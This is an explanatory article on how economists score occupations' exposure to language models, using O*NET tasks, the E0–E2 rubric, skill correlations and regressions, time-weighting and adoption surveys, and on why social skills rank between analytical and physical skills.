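# Which Skills Are Most Exposed to AI, and Why Social Skills Score Lower than Analysis and Management

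## What an exposure score and a skill profile measure

Exposure to artificial intelligence measures how much of the work in a job an AI system could speed up. Since 2023, economists have calculated exposure to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for nearly every occupation in the United States. They then identify the skills that high-scoring occupations rely on. Reading, writing, analysis and some management skills tend to go with high scores, and physical skills go with low ones. Social skills such as negotiation and persuasion usually fall in between.

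*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives survey researchers an exposure score of 84 out of 100 and finds no task in a stonemason's job that a language model could speed up substantially. A survey researcher drafts questionnaires and writes up results, which a chatbot can do quickly, while a stonemason cuts and lays stone. It is harder to explain why social skills score in the middle, because chatbots hold a conversation well. Researchers find this pattern by combining each occupation's exposure score with ratings of the skills the occupation needs, and the pattern is easy to misread without knowing how they arrive at both.

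### How O*NET describes a job

The exposure scores and skill profiles both draw on O*NET, a database of occupations from the US Department of Labor. For each occupation, O*NET lists tasks, which are short statements of what people in the job do. The list for cardiologists includes treating cardiac arrests, calculating the area of a heart valve from the speed of blood flow, and answering patients' questions about their health. The May 2026 release contains 18,796 tasks, according to O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026). O*NET marks a task as core if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. Other rated tasks are supplemental.

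Many tasks also have a tag for a broader "detailed work activity", which several occupations can share. For example, the activity of carrying out sales or other financial transactions covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who e-mails order confirmations. Only the merchant does the whole task at a computer. Eloundou and colleagues concluded from cases like this that scoring activities alone was too imprecise.

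O*NET also describes occupations through 35 skills. Eight analysts rate each skill in each occupation for importance, from 1 to 5, and level, from 0 to 7. Importance is how much the job depends on the skill, and level is how advanced the skill has to be. Auer, Köpfer and Švéda (2024), in *The rise of generative AI*, repeat O*NET's example that speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level of it because they argue before judges and juries.

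An occupation's skill profile is its set of importance ratings. In O*NET, chief executives get 4.13 for writing and 4.38 for critical thinking, but only 1.63 for science. Facilities managers get 3.25 for writing and 3.75 for critical thinking in a later round of O*NET ratings. Farm equipment mechanics get 2.88 for writing, 2.75 for social perceptiveness and 2.00 for negotiation in the O*NET dictionary. The differences between occupations are fairly small because nearly every job involves some reading, writing and dealing with people. Each rating applies to the job as a whole, so it does not show how many hours a skill takes up or which tasks use it.

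O*NET sorts the 35 skills into the following categories.

| O*NET category | Skills | Usual name in discussions of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills (10) | Reading comprehension, active listening, writing, speaking, mathematics, science, critical thinking, active learning, learning strategies, monitoring | Mostly "cognitive" |
| Complex problem solving (1) | Complex problem solving | "Problem-solving" |
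| Systems skills (3) | Judgment and decision making, systems analysis, systems evaluation | "Analytic", sometimes "problem-solving" |
| Resource-management skills (4) | Management of time, financial resources, material resources and personnel | "Management" |
| Social skills (6) | Social perceptiveness, coordination, persuasion, negotiation, instructing, service orientation | "Social" |
| Technical skills (11) | Programming, operations analysis, technology design, equipment selection, installation, operations monitoring, operation and control, equipment maintenance, troubleshooting, repairing, quality control analysis | "Technical" or "physical", with programming usually apart |

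Everyday terms match these categories only loosely. "Cognitive" is not a skill category in O*NET, and Auer and colleagues apply the word to the whole list, including negotiation and troubleshooting. Active listening and speaking count as basic skills, although most people would call them social. Personnel management includes motivating and directing people, but it is in the resource-management group with budgeting. A finding that social skills rank below basic or management skills therefore depends partly on how O*NET groups them. Since May 2026, O*NET has called the basic group "essential skills" and the other 25 "transferable skills", but the 2023 research uses the older names.

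### The rubric behind the best-known scores

Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, scored tasks with a rubric, a written set of rules for assigning labels. A rater reads a task and chooses among these labels:

- E0, no exposure: a language model cannot halve the time the task takes, or can do so only with a worse result.
- E1, direct exposure: a worker with a chatbot alone could do the task in half the time or less, at equal quality.
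- E2, exposure with added software: a chatbot alone would not be enough, but software that someone could build on top of the model would halve the time.

The full rubric has an extra label, E3, for tasks that need a system that can read or create images. The label is there for raters' convenience, and the analysis merges it with E2.

Because the 50% threshold is sharp, a one-hour task counts in full if it falls to 30 minutes and not at all if it falls to 35. Eloundou and colleagues call the figure somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily and because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimated ones. In their own trial labelling, the tasks that met the threshold were roughly those where the model could do the core of the task or nearly all of it.

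Quality counts as equal if a third party, typically the recipient of the work, "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". This condition is hardest to meet where people care who is serving them. Under the rubric, raters should also choose E0 for any task that needs a high degree of human contact, such as an in-person demonstration. The rule leaves room for judgement. One of the rubric's own examples, negotiating purchases or contracts, gets an E2 on the reasoning that each side could write down its position and a model could help settle the dispute, though many people would have to accept the new tool first.

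Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and a model that could handle up to 2,000 words of text and had no information from the past year. Those limits date from 2023. Chatbots can now process much longer documents and search the web, so some tasks rated E2 because of the limits would be E1 today.

The human raters were the researchers, who labelled the plainly physical activities, and contractors with experience reviewing OpenAI's models. Few had worked in the occupations they were judging. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled the tasks separately. People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed (E1), but each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who assigned that many labels at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was 0.22 for direct exposure and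 0.65 for direct and software exposure combined. Agreement was much closer for whole occupations, where disagreements over single tasks partly cancel out. Points of disagreement included tasks that several people would have to do differently, such as meetings and negotiations, and tasks that customarily call for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling.

### From labelled tasks to a score

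To score an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues add up its labelled tasks in three ways. In the formulas, E1 and E2 stand for the share of the occupation's tasks with that label:

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound that counts only the work a chatbot could speed up on its own. Zeta is an upper bound that assumes someone builds all the useful software. Beta gives software-dependent tasks half weight because that software takes further investment. Eloundou and colleagues use beta unless they specify another measure. With human labels, the average occupation scores 0.14 on alpha, 0.30 on beta and 0.46 on zeta.

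To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose an events coordinator at a conference centre has ten tasks, which a rater labels as follows.

| Task | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Write invitations and programme notes | Core | E1 |
| Draft replies to routine enquiries | Core | E1 |
| Summarise written feedback from visitors | Core | E1 |
| Compare suppliers' quotes with past contracts | Core | E2 |
| Plan staff shifts from the booking system | Core | E2 |
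| Negotiate prices with caterers | Core | E2 |
| Greet speakers and sort out problems in the room | Core | E0 |
| Design posters | Supplemental | E2 |
| Show new stewards how to run a session | Supplemental | E0 |
| Set out chairs and test microphones | Supplemental | E0 |

Three of the coordinator's ten tasks are E1 and four are E2, so alpha is 0.30, beta is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50, and zeta is 0.70. In many of their calculations, Eloundou and colleagues count each core task twice. The coordinator's tasks then have a total weight of 17, with 6 from E1 tasks and 7 from E2 tasks, and beta rises to (6 + 3.5) / 17, or about 0.56. That would put the job in the top quarter, since three-quarters of occupations score 0.47 or less on the human ratings.

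A beta of 0.50 does not mean that AI could save the coordinator half the working day, because tasks of the same type count equally whether they take a morning or five minutes. Quite different jobs can also have the same score. An occupation with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks has a beta of 0.50, and so does one with ten E2 tasks. A chatbot alone could already speed up half of the tasks in the first job, while any speedup in the second depends on software that may not exist. Eloundou and colleagues note that barbers score oddly high, which they attribute to ignoring how much each task matters to the job. Weighting tasks by importance did not change their overall findings. They also raise the more basic concern that a list of tasks may leave out skills that a job requires but nobody has written down, in which case the exposure scores would miss that part of the work.

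### Exposed tasks, exposed occupations and the skills that go with them

The claim that "writing is highly exposed to AI" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another. The conference centre can illustrate the differences if it also employs a technician for its sound system.

A task in a job's list counts as exposed if it is rated E1 or E2. Writing fault reports is an exposed task for the technician because a chatbot could halve the time it takes. The technician's other tasks are mounting speakers, running cables and replacing parts, so the occupation as a whole scores close to zero.

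An exposed occupation has a high total, as the coordinator's does, but some of its tasks can still gain nothing from AI. Greeting speakers and calming a room when the projector fails take as long as before, and the centre may value those tasks most.

Researchers link a skill to AI exposure by checking whether the occupations where it is rated more important also have higher exposure scores. O*NET's analysts might well rate active listening as important for an events coordinator because of the hours spent with speakers and caterers, but most of the job's exposure score comes from invitations, e-mails and spreadsheets. If enough office jobs combine tasks this way, active listening will be associated with high exposure even if no model can listen. Eloundou and colleagues do find a positive association for active listening, though their rubric assumes a model that works with text.

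Testing whether AI can perform a skill means giving a model the work and judging the result. Suppose a chatbot can diagnose why a loudspeaker hums from a written description, and is right as often as the technician. It can then do some troubleshooting. But if the diagnosis takes the technician five minutes and the repair takes 40, the chatbot saves at most a ninth of the time, and the task stays at E0. Troubleshooting is common in hands-on jobs like this one, so it can be associated with low exposure scores however good models become at diagnosis.

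AI that can perform a skill can also affect workers who use that skill differently. Auer and colleagues give the example of an AI that can keep accounts, which relieves a doctor of administrative work and leaves more time for patients, but puts a bookkeeper's job at risk. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure to cover both outcomes.

### Other ways to measure exposure

The rubric is one of several methods in use. Ability-based measures start from human abilities instead of a list of tasks. According to Auer and colleagues, the index of Felten and colleagues (2021) uses a crowdsourced survey to link ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 abilities in O*NET, then weights each ability by its importance and prevalence in an occupation. Auer and colleagues' own skill-level measure counts a skill as exposed when the level a job requires is within an assumed AI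 capability, and scales the result by the share of the job spent at a computer.

In simulation-based measures, a model acts out the work. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, had a model play a worker using a chatbot, split each task into steps and estimate the time saved on each step. Benchmarks test models on sample pieces of work and grade the answers; OpenAI's GDPval does this for 44 occupations. Measures of logged use count the tasks that appear in people's conversations with a chatbot. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic's figures for January 2026 covered 17.2% of O*NET tasks. Surveys measure the adoption rate, which is the share of workers who say they use generative AI.

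Exposure measures built in different ways can rank jobs differently. Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with older ones and found that a 2018 ability-based index by Felten and colleagues was mostly unrelated to theirs after they controlled for the other measures. They suggest that scoring individual tasks gives a different view of a job than linking AI to workers' abilities.

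## Which skills go with high exposure scores

Researchers who compare exposure scores with skill ratings agree that reading and writing rank highest and equipment skills lowest. Social skills, critical thinking and science fall in between, and their order can depend on how researchers group the skills, how large a time saving they count as exposure, and whether they analyze the skills separately or together.

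### Families of skills

Kochhar (2023), in *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, ranked the skills by family for the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. Analysts started with 41 broad work activities, such as getting information or handling and moving objects, which O*NET rates for importance in every occupation. They judged 16 of these activities to have high exposure to AI, 16 medium and nine low. For each occupation, they averaged the importance ratings within each group, then divided the high-exposure average by the sum of the three averages. Mechanical drafters, who prepare drawings of machinery, average 3.28 for high-exposure activities, 2.88 for medium and 2.16 for low, so their score is 3.28 / 8.32, or 0.39. The analysts classed the quarter of occupations with the highest scores as "most exposed", and 19% of American workers held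 one of these jobs in 2022.

Kochhar then sorted O*NET's 35 skills into five families and reported, for each family, how many workers in the most exposed jobs were in jobs where that family was most important.

| Family | Skills in it | Share of workers in the most exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Reading comprehension, writing, speaking, active listening, critical thinking, active learning, learning strategies, judgment and decision making | 59% |
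| Analytical | Science, mathematics, programming, complex problem solving, systems analysis, systems evaluation, operations analysis, technology design | 48% |
| Managerial | Management of time, money, materials and personnel | 34% |
| Social | Social perceptiveness, coordination, persuasion, negotiation, instructing, service orientation, monitoring | 26% |
| Mechanical | Equipment selection, installation, operation monitoring, operation and control, equipment maintenance, troubleshooting, repairing, quality control analysis | 2% |

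The shares add up to 169% because one job can count under several families. Chief executives, for example, have an average importance rating of 4.08 for fundamental skills, 4.06 for managerial, 3.87 for social, 3.03 for analytical and 1.31 for mechanical, so three families matter about equally. Kochhar does not say when a family counts as most important. The percentages make most sense if the rule was the same as for exposure, with a family counting as most important in the quarter of occupations that have the highest average for it. If the rule were instead to pick the top family within each job, analytical skills would rarely come first, because they include programming and technology design, which few jobs need. Yet their share is 48%.

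If that reading is right, a skill family with no link to exposure would get roughly 25%, allowing for the difference between counting occupations and counting workers. Social skills, at 26%, would then be about as common in the most exposed jobs as elsewhere, and mechanical skills would be almost absent from those jobs.

Social skills also rank low partly because of the method. Five of the nine low-exposure activities involve dealing with people: maintaining relationships, caring for others, resolving conflicts and negotiating, building teams, and coaching. A job that needs negotiation skills usually involves a lot of negotiating, so it ranks lower on exposure even before the comparison with skill ratings. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, count negotiating purchases as exposed once the right software exists.

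The Pew analysts put selling, teaching and coordinating in the medium-exposure group. They rated working directly with the public as highly exposed because AI seemed able to do most of the detailed tasks under that heading, such as answering customers' questions. The 26% figure combines facts about jobs with a 2023 judgement about what AI could do.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market*, which first circulated in 2023, scored 1,606 occupations from China's official classification for AI exposure. They gave each occupation's description to three language models, GPT-4 and the Chinese systems GLM and InternLM, and had each model apply a version of the Eloundou rubric eight times. They also had the models score five kinds of work that the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor defined in 2011. These categories separate routine from non-routine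 work and cognitive from manual work.

Non-routine cognitive work had the highest exposure scores, especially analytical work. Interpersonal work scored lower. Chen and colleagues describe it as relatively unaffected in one passage and as between cognitive and manual work in another. Teachers were among the most exposed occupations, even though O*NET classes instructing as a social skill.

The Chinese result mattered at the time because it went against what economists had learned from earlier computers. Those computers took over routine work, whose steps a programmer could write down, and left analysis and judgement to people. The study's measurements are rougher than those in its American counterparts. The Chinese classification does not break occupations into separate tasks, so the models scored each occupation whole, and their scores often differed. The average score was 0.44 from GLM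 and 0.18 from InternLM, and the correlation between any two models across the 1,606 occupations was below 0.3. The models also rated routine manual work as considerably exposed, while Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure in the United States falls as routine manual work becomes a larger part of a job.

### Single skills and the size of the time saving

The average for a family of skills can hide large differences between them. Wan and colleagues examined O*NET's ten basic skills and programming separately. They scored 857 occupations for exposure using their simulation and a version of the Eloundou rubric that Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger updated for newer models in 2026. They calculated the correlation between each skill's importance and exposure across occupations. A correlation of +1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear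 link, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

They counted a task as at least moderately exposed if a chatbot would save a quarter of the time or more, and as highly exposed if it would save half or more. As in the 2023 scores, each task counts equally.

| Skill | Simulation, at least 25% saved | Simulation, at least 50% saved | Rubric, at least 50% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
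| Writing | +0.75 | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Reading comprehension | +0.75 | +0.21 | +0.37 |
| Critical thinking | +0.67 | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| Speaking | +0.66 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Active learning | +0.66 | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| Active listening | +0.64 | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Programming | +0.56 | +0.09 | +0.52 |
| Learning strategies | +0.56 | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics | +0.53 | +0.10 | +0.32 |
| Monitoring | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.07 |
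| Science | +0.29 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Variation in exposure that the skills explain together | 71.8% | 8.5% | 52.8% |

At the 25% threshold, reading and writing have the strongest links to exposure, followed closely by critical thinking. At this threshold, the skills explain 71.8% of the variation in exposure under the simulation and 73.8% under the rubric.

British evidence also links high exposure to reading and writing. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) builds an exposure index for British jobs nine times, each time with a different language model as the rater. On average, workers in the two more skilled groups of occupations score 37 percentile points higher than workers in the two less skilled groups, and the gap is at least 31 points with every rater. The paper attributes the gap to jobs built around long-form reading and writing, which are concentrated among professionals and managers.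 The order of the two upper groups is much less certain, because they are only four points apart and two of the nine raters reverse them.

The results are very different at the 50% threshold under the simulation. Together, the skills explain only 8.5% of the variation in exposure, and learning strategies (choosing good methods for learning or teaching) is linked to exposure as strongly as writing is. Wan and colleagues conclude that high exposure is spread thinly across many kinds of occupation rather than concentrated in jobs that depend on any one skill.

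One of their worked examples, the computer programmer's task of writing, reviewing and rewriting programs, suggests why this happens. The model playing the programmer split the task into eight steps totaling 290 minutes and estimated that a chatbot would save 115 of them, or about 40%. Savings on individual steps range from 10 of the 45 minutes spent studying the existing code to 25 of the 45 minutes spent drafting the core algorithm. (Wan and colleagues drop steps that belong to other tasks before totaling, so their final figure may differ.) A 40% saving meets the 25% threshold but not the 50% one. If much of a programmer's central work is like this, it would help explain why the correlation for programming drops from +0.56 to +0.09.

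Under the rubric, the link with skills survives at the strict threshold, and programming becomes the most strongly linked of the eleven skills. Raters using the rubric compare each task with a list of capabilities that models supposedly have, such as data analysis and idea generation. These capabilities resemble skills, which may partly explain why the scores follow skill ratings so closely. Wan and colleagues doubt that models fully have every capability on the list, and put more trust in the step-by-step estimates. Those estimates also come from a model, so the disagreement does not prove the rubric wrong, but it weakens any claim that language models will halve the time for most work in jobs that are heavy on reading and writing. There is much better evidence that they can save a quarter of the time.

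### Why critical thinking can have a plus or a minus sign

These correlations seem to contradict the skill analysis in the best-known exposure study. Eloundou and colleagues tested the same eleven skills in 2023 and concluded that occupations needing science and critical thinking were less likely to be affected by language models. Their figures for beta appear below, next to the correlations Wan and colleagues obtained with the updated rubric at the 25% threshold.

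| Skill | Correlation with exposure (2026) | Regression coefficient for beta (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.58 | +0.623 |
| Reading comprehension | +0.78 | +0.470 |
| Writing | +0.76 | +0.467 |
| Active listening | +0.69 | +0.214 |
| Mathematics | +0.53 | +0.161 |
| Speaking | +0.68 | +0.133 |
| Active learning | +0.63 | −0.065 |
| Monitoring | +0.39 | −0.149 |
| Critical thinking | +0.64 | −0.196 |
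| Learning strategies | +0.54 | −0.209 |
| Science | +0.34 | −0.230 |

All eleven correlations are positive, but five of the regression coefficients are negative. Some of the difference may come from the raters, the year and the threshold, but the larger reason is that the two columns measure different things. A correlation shows whether occupations that need more critical thinking tend to have higher exposure, whatever else they need. A regression predicts exposure from all eleven skills at once, so its coefficient for critical thinking compares occupations that need similar levels of the other ten.

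The same skill can have a positive correlation with exposure and a negative coefficient, as in this invented example of six jobs. Skills are rated from 1 to 5, and exposure is scored out of 100.

| Job | Writing | Critical thinking | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel sorter | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Machine repairer | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Receptionist | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Ward nurse | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Copy editor | 4 | 4 | 50 |
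| Trial lawyer | 4 | 5 | 40 |

Jobs rated higher on critical thinking tend to have higher exposure scores when no other factors are taken into account. The one job rated 2 scores 10, jobs rated 3 average 15, those rated 4 average 35, and the one job rated 5 scores 40. The correlation is +0.66, and each extra point of critical thinking goes with about 12 more points of exposure.

Now compare jobs with the same writing rating. The machine repairer needs more critical thinking than the parcel sorter and scores 10 points lower. The nurse scores 10 points below the receptionist, and the lawyer 10 points below the copy editor. A regression on both skills finds this pattern exactly:

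exposure = 30 × writing − 10 × critical thinking − 30

In this example, critical thinking correlates positively with exposure only because jobs that need more of it also tend to need more writing, which is associated with much higher exposure. Once the regression accounts for writing, the link between critical thinking and exposure is negative.

The 2023 coefficients work the same way. Eloundou and colleagues rescaled each skill rating to run from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of −0.196 means that moving from the bottom to the top of the critical-thinking scale lowers the predicted beta by 0.196 if the other ten ratings don't change. In real occupations, the other ratings usually change too. If one job rates half the scale higher than another in reading, writing and critical thinking, and the two are otherwise alike, the regression predicts that its beta will be 0.5 × (0.470 + 0.467 − 0.196),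 or 0.37, higher.

The negative coefficient is therefore weak evidence that jobs which need critical thinking are less exposed. It measures how exposure varies with critical thinking when reading, writing, programming and the other skills in the regression are held constant. In a repairer's or a nurse's job, the critical thinking that is unrelated to those skills may be judgement about a machine or a patient, which a text model in 2023 could do little to speed up. Eloundou and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their standard error for critical thinking is small, at 0.033, so chance is unlikely to account for the sign, but the coefficient could change if the regression included other skills. It omits complex problem solving, judgment and decision making, and all of the management and social skills.

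The correlation shows more directly which skills go with high exposure. The regression coefficient is useful for finding what separates jobs that involve similar amounts of reading and writing.

### Which skills count as social

The two skill-by-skill analyses give the most detailed results, but neither includes O*NET's six social skills (negotiation, persuasion, coordination, instructing, service orientation and social perceptiveness). The closest skills they cover are active listening, speaking and monitoring, which means checking how well people or organisations are performing. O*NET classes all three as basic skills, while Kochhar groups monitoring with the social skills but keeps listening and speaking with reading and writing.

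The choice of which skills count as social can reverse the ranking. If social skills means active listening and speaking, as it might in everyday use, they are more closely linked with exposure than analytical skills are. At the 25% threshold, the simulation correlations that Wan and colleagues report average 0.65 for these two skills and 0.46 for science, mathematics and programming, the only members of Kochhar's analytical family in their table. If social skills means Kochhar's seven, only monitoring has a figure, and its correlation of 0.37 is the second lowest in the table.

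The label "analytical" has a similar problem. Many people would call critical thinking, which has a correlation of 0.67, the main analytical skill, but Kochhar counts it as fundamental. Moving it to the analytical group would raise the group's average correlation from 0.46 to 0.51, still below listening and speaking.

Regrouping the skills affects a single occupation's average rating less than it affects the correlations. Chief executives average 3.87 over Kochhar's seven social skills and 3.83 without monitoring. The effect on the correlations is large because each skill's importance varies differently across occupations. Speaking matters most in office and professional jobs, while monitoring is important for shift supervisors and nurses as well as executives.

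Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, grouped skills statistically instead of sorting them by hand. Fan applied principal component analysis, which reduces many overlapping measurements to a few summary ones, to about 200 O*NET descriptions of skills, abilities, knowledge, activities and working conditions. Fan then built cognitive, manual and interpersonal indices from the result. To measure exposure, Fan used GPT-4o to judge whether AI could do each of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations without human intervention, which is a harder test than whether AI saves time.

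Exposure on this measure rises with an occupation's cognitive requirements and falls with its manual ones. It also rises with interpersonal requirements, but the pattern is noisier. Fan's examples show why. The interpersonal index makes up 22% of the skill requirements of licensed practical nurses, and AI could do 8% of their tasks. The figures are 18% and 28% for chief executives, 14% and 86% for economists and market researchers, and 1% and 2% for sewing machine operators. Jobs with a lot of personal contact and jobs with hardly any can both have low exposure, so the interpersonal index alone is a weak guide to a job's score.

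### A weaker link is still a positive one

A skill can rank low on exposure because its link to exposure scores is positive but weaker than the link for writing, or because the link is negative, meaning that occupations relying more on the skill tend to have lower scores. Equipment skills have a negative link. Most of the evidence suggests that social skills have a weak positive one.

Fan's interpersonal index is one piece of that evidence, and records of how people use the chatbot Claude are another. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) matched these records with skill ratings for 744 occupations. They found a correlation of −0.456 for operation and control, the skill of running equipment, and positive correlations for negotiation and persuasion. The Pew figures are consistent with this. About 27.5 million Americans worked in the most exposed jobs in 2022. Social skills were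 among the most important for 26% of them, or roughly 7 million people, and mechanical skills were for about half a million.

The Chinese scores give the least support for a positive link between interpersonal work and exposure, since Chen and colleagues list interpersonal work with non-routine physical work as relatively unaffected by language models. But a low score for interpersonal work means that the models rated it as having less to speed up, which leaves open whether occupations with more of it have lower scores overall. Managers and teachers, for example, do a great deal of both interpersonal work and writing, and their exposure scores reflect both.

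## Whether the ranking holds for time spent and actual use

The scores behind these rankings don't account for how long each task takes or whether anyone uses AI for it. Since 2025, researchers have compared the rankings with working time, workers' reports of using AI, and chatbot companies' conversation records. They have also had different models apply the same rubric to see how much the scores depend on the rater.

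### Weighting tasks by time

Giving core tasks double weight, as Eloundou and colleagues often do, is a poor substitute for knowing how long each task takes. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of the working day spent on each of about 17,500 tasks in 876 occupations. Whether a task was core or supplemental explained only 1.3% of the variation in those shares.

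Their method multiplies how often workers do a task by how long it takes to do once. O*NET's worker surveys supply the frequency, on a scale from yearly or less to hourly or more, but no public source gives the duration. When the researchers asked a language model for durations directly, the answers added up to more hours than people work. They then asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer to do once. They used the answers to rank each occupation's tasks, then calculated durations that match the ranking and fill a seven-hour day.

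Ranking tasks by duration does not determine how long each one takes. Suppose a clerk works seven hours a day, answers one phone call an hour and writes one report a day, and the model judges that the report takes longer than a call. The calls could take 12 minutes each, leaving 5 hours 36 minutes for the report, or 30 minutes each, leaving 3 hours 30 minutes. The range of possible durations is narrower for an occupation with 20 ranked tasks, because each task has to take longer than the one below it. Where several solutions remain, the calculation uses the one with the widest gap between the longest and shortest tasks, which could exaggerate the contrast. The researchers also tried the opposite rule, which keeps the time shares as even as possible, and the overall exposure results hardly changed.

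As a check on the rankings, 52 workers in five occupations said which of their own tasks take longest. The method's rankings agreed with the workers' combined rankings at a Kendall's tau of 0.50 to 0.66, where 1 means two orderings match and a value around 0 means they are unrelated. A typical worker agreed with the combined ranking about as closely as the method did. Agreement was weakest for customer service representatives, one of the jobs that the new weights move down the list, and only that result could plausibly be due to chance.

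For actuaries, who calculate insurance risks and premiums, exposure depends heavily on whether tasks are weighted by time. Under the updated rubric, 37% of their tasks are highly exposed, so the job looks only moderately exposed if every task counts equally. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks fill 89% of an actuary's time, or about 6 hours 13 minutes of a seven-hour day. They include analysing statistics, calculating premiums and working out whether a plan or company is financially sound. The unexposed tasks make up most of the list but take only about 47 minutes a day. Many of them are social, such as negotiating terms and conditions, explaining contract changes to customers and testifying before public agencies.

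The weights can also lower a score. Massage therapists write treatment plans, keep records and refer clients to other therapists, but they spend most of the day on massage.

| Occupation | Share of tasks highly exposed | Share of working time highly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Economists | 44% | 88% |
| Brokerage clerks | 80% | 83% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
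| Insurance claims clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |

Weighting by time spent replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer-service jobs, such as telemarketers, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks. Most of the jobs that replace them are analytical, including actuaries, statisticians, economists, credit analysts and judicial law clerks. The 25 least exposed occupations stay the same.

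The change at the top is smaller than a count of 11 suggests, since some of the jobs that left the list are more exposed than before. Brokerage clerks and bookkeeping clerks both gained a few points, but analytical jobs gained more. The clerical and service jobs whose scores fell mostly deal with customers, including claims clerks, loan interviewers, travel agents and customer service representatives. Typists, payroll clerks, proofreaders and data entry keyers, who mainly process documents, kept their places. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the drops, that updating a record or processing a claim is quick, while the tasks that fill more of the day require judgement or personal contact and are less exposed.

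Weighting by time spent hardly changes the link between skills and exposure. The correlation between writing and simulation-based exposure falls from 0.75 to 0.72, and the correlations for the other basic skills change by no more than about 0.03. The test covers the same eleven skills that Wan and colleagues used, so the social and management skills still have no time-weighted figure.

### What workers say they use AI for

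Workers may still do a task by hand even if it takes up half their day and a chatbot could do it easily. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured adoption directly in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveying nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten O*NET activities that matter most in their occupation, ticked the ones they do, and then marked those for which they regularly use generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI on the job.

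Adoption is highest in computing and professional work. It reaches 87% among computer and information research scientists, 85% among information security analysts, and about 80% among public relations specialists, financial advisers and chief executives. It is 5% among animal caretakers, 8% among receptionists, and 10% among both licensed practical nurses and house painters.

Rates for single activities are lower. The highest are for reading documents to gather technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and analysing data to find trends (58%). Activities that involve other people are spread across the whole range. About 55% of workers who collaborate with others on design specifications use AI for it, as do 40% of those who resolve personnel or operational problems and 12% of those who help people get additional services. Nobody reported using AI to present a menu to customers.

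Exposure scores explain part of the variation in adoption across occupations. The beta score of Eloundou and colleagues explains 40% and their zeta score explains 50%. Their alpha score, which counts only what a 2023 chatbot could do unaided, explains about 5%. The ability-based index of Felten and colleagues explains the most, at 53%. Bick and colleagues report a range of 5% to 53% for the scores they tested, although one of those, a 2018 score for older machine learning, explains less than 1%.

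The largest misses have a pattern. Bick and colleagues used zeta to predict each occupation's adoption rate and compared the prediction with the survey.

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
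| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Workers in clerical and customer-facing jobs use AI much less than their exposure scores predict. This fits the time-weighted results, though the two tests measure different things. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have weaker technical skills or less reason to adopt AI, or that rules on confidential data may limit their use. They think chief executives and teachers use AI more than predicted because people in those jobs have more say over how they work. The survey did not test either explanation.

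Some of the odder figures may be noise. The survey covers nearly 14,000 workers, but its tables include any occupation or activity with at least 20 responses, and 20 is too few for a precise estimate. If 10% of workers used AI for an activity, a sample of 20 would contain no users about one time in eight. That could be why the rate for recording service or repair activities, which is a writing task, came out at zero. Respondents may also overlook AI built into software they already use, so Bick and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound.

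The scores are much weaker at predicting an individual's AI use. Occupation explains 18% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI at work, and zeta explains 8%. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for a particular task. This rises to 44% after also accounting for some workers using AI more than others across all their tasks. Age, education, race and sex explain little of the difference between workers.

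The split is broadly similar among Korean workers. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), 52% of them use generative AI for work. Adoption is concentrated in professional, managerial and office jobs and is markedly lower in service, sales and manual jobs. It also rises with an exposure index built on Felten's method.

### What chatbot records show

AI companies can see what people type, so their data don't depend on self-report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each sorted samples of conversations into O*NET's categories and published the share in each. The shares differ considerably between companies, which suggests the records don't measure the same thing. Bick and colleagues compared the shares across 332 work activities and found a correlation of 0.38 between ChatGPT and Claude, 0.26 between ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and 0.08 between Claude and Copilot.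 The correlations between the companies' shares and Bick and colleagues' own survey range from 0.10 to 0.34.

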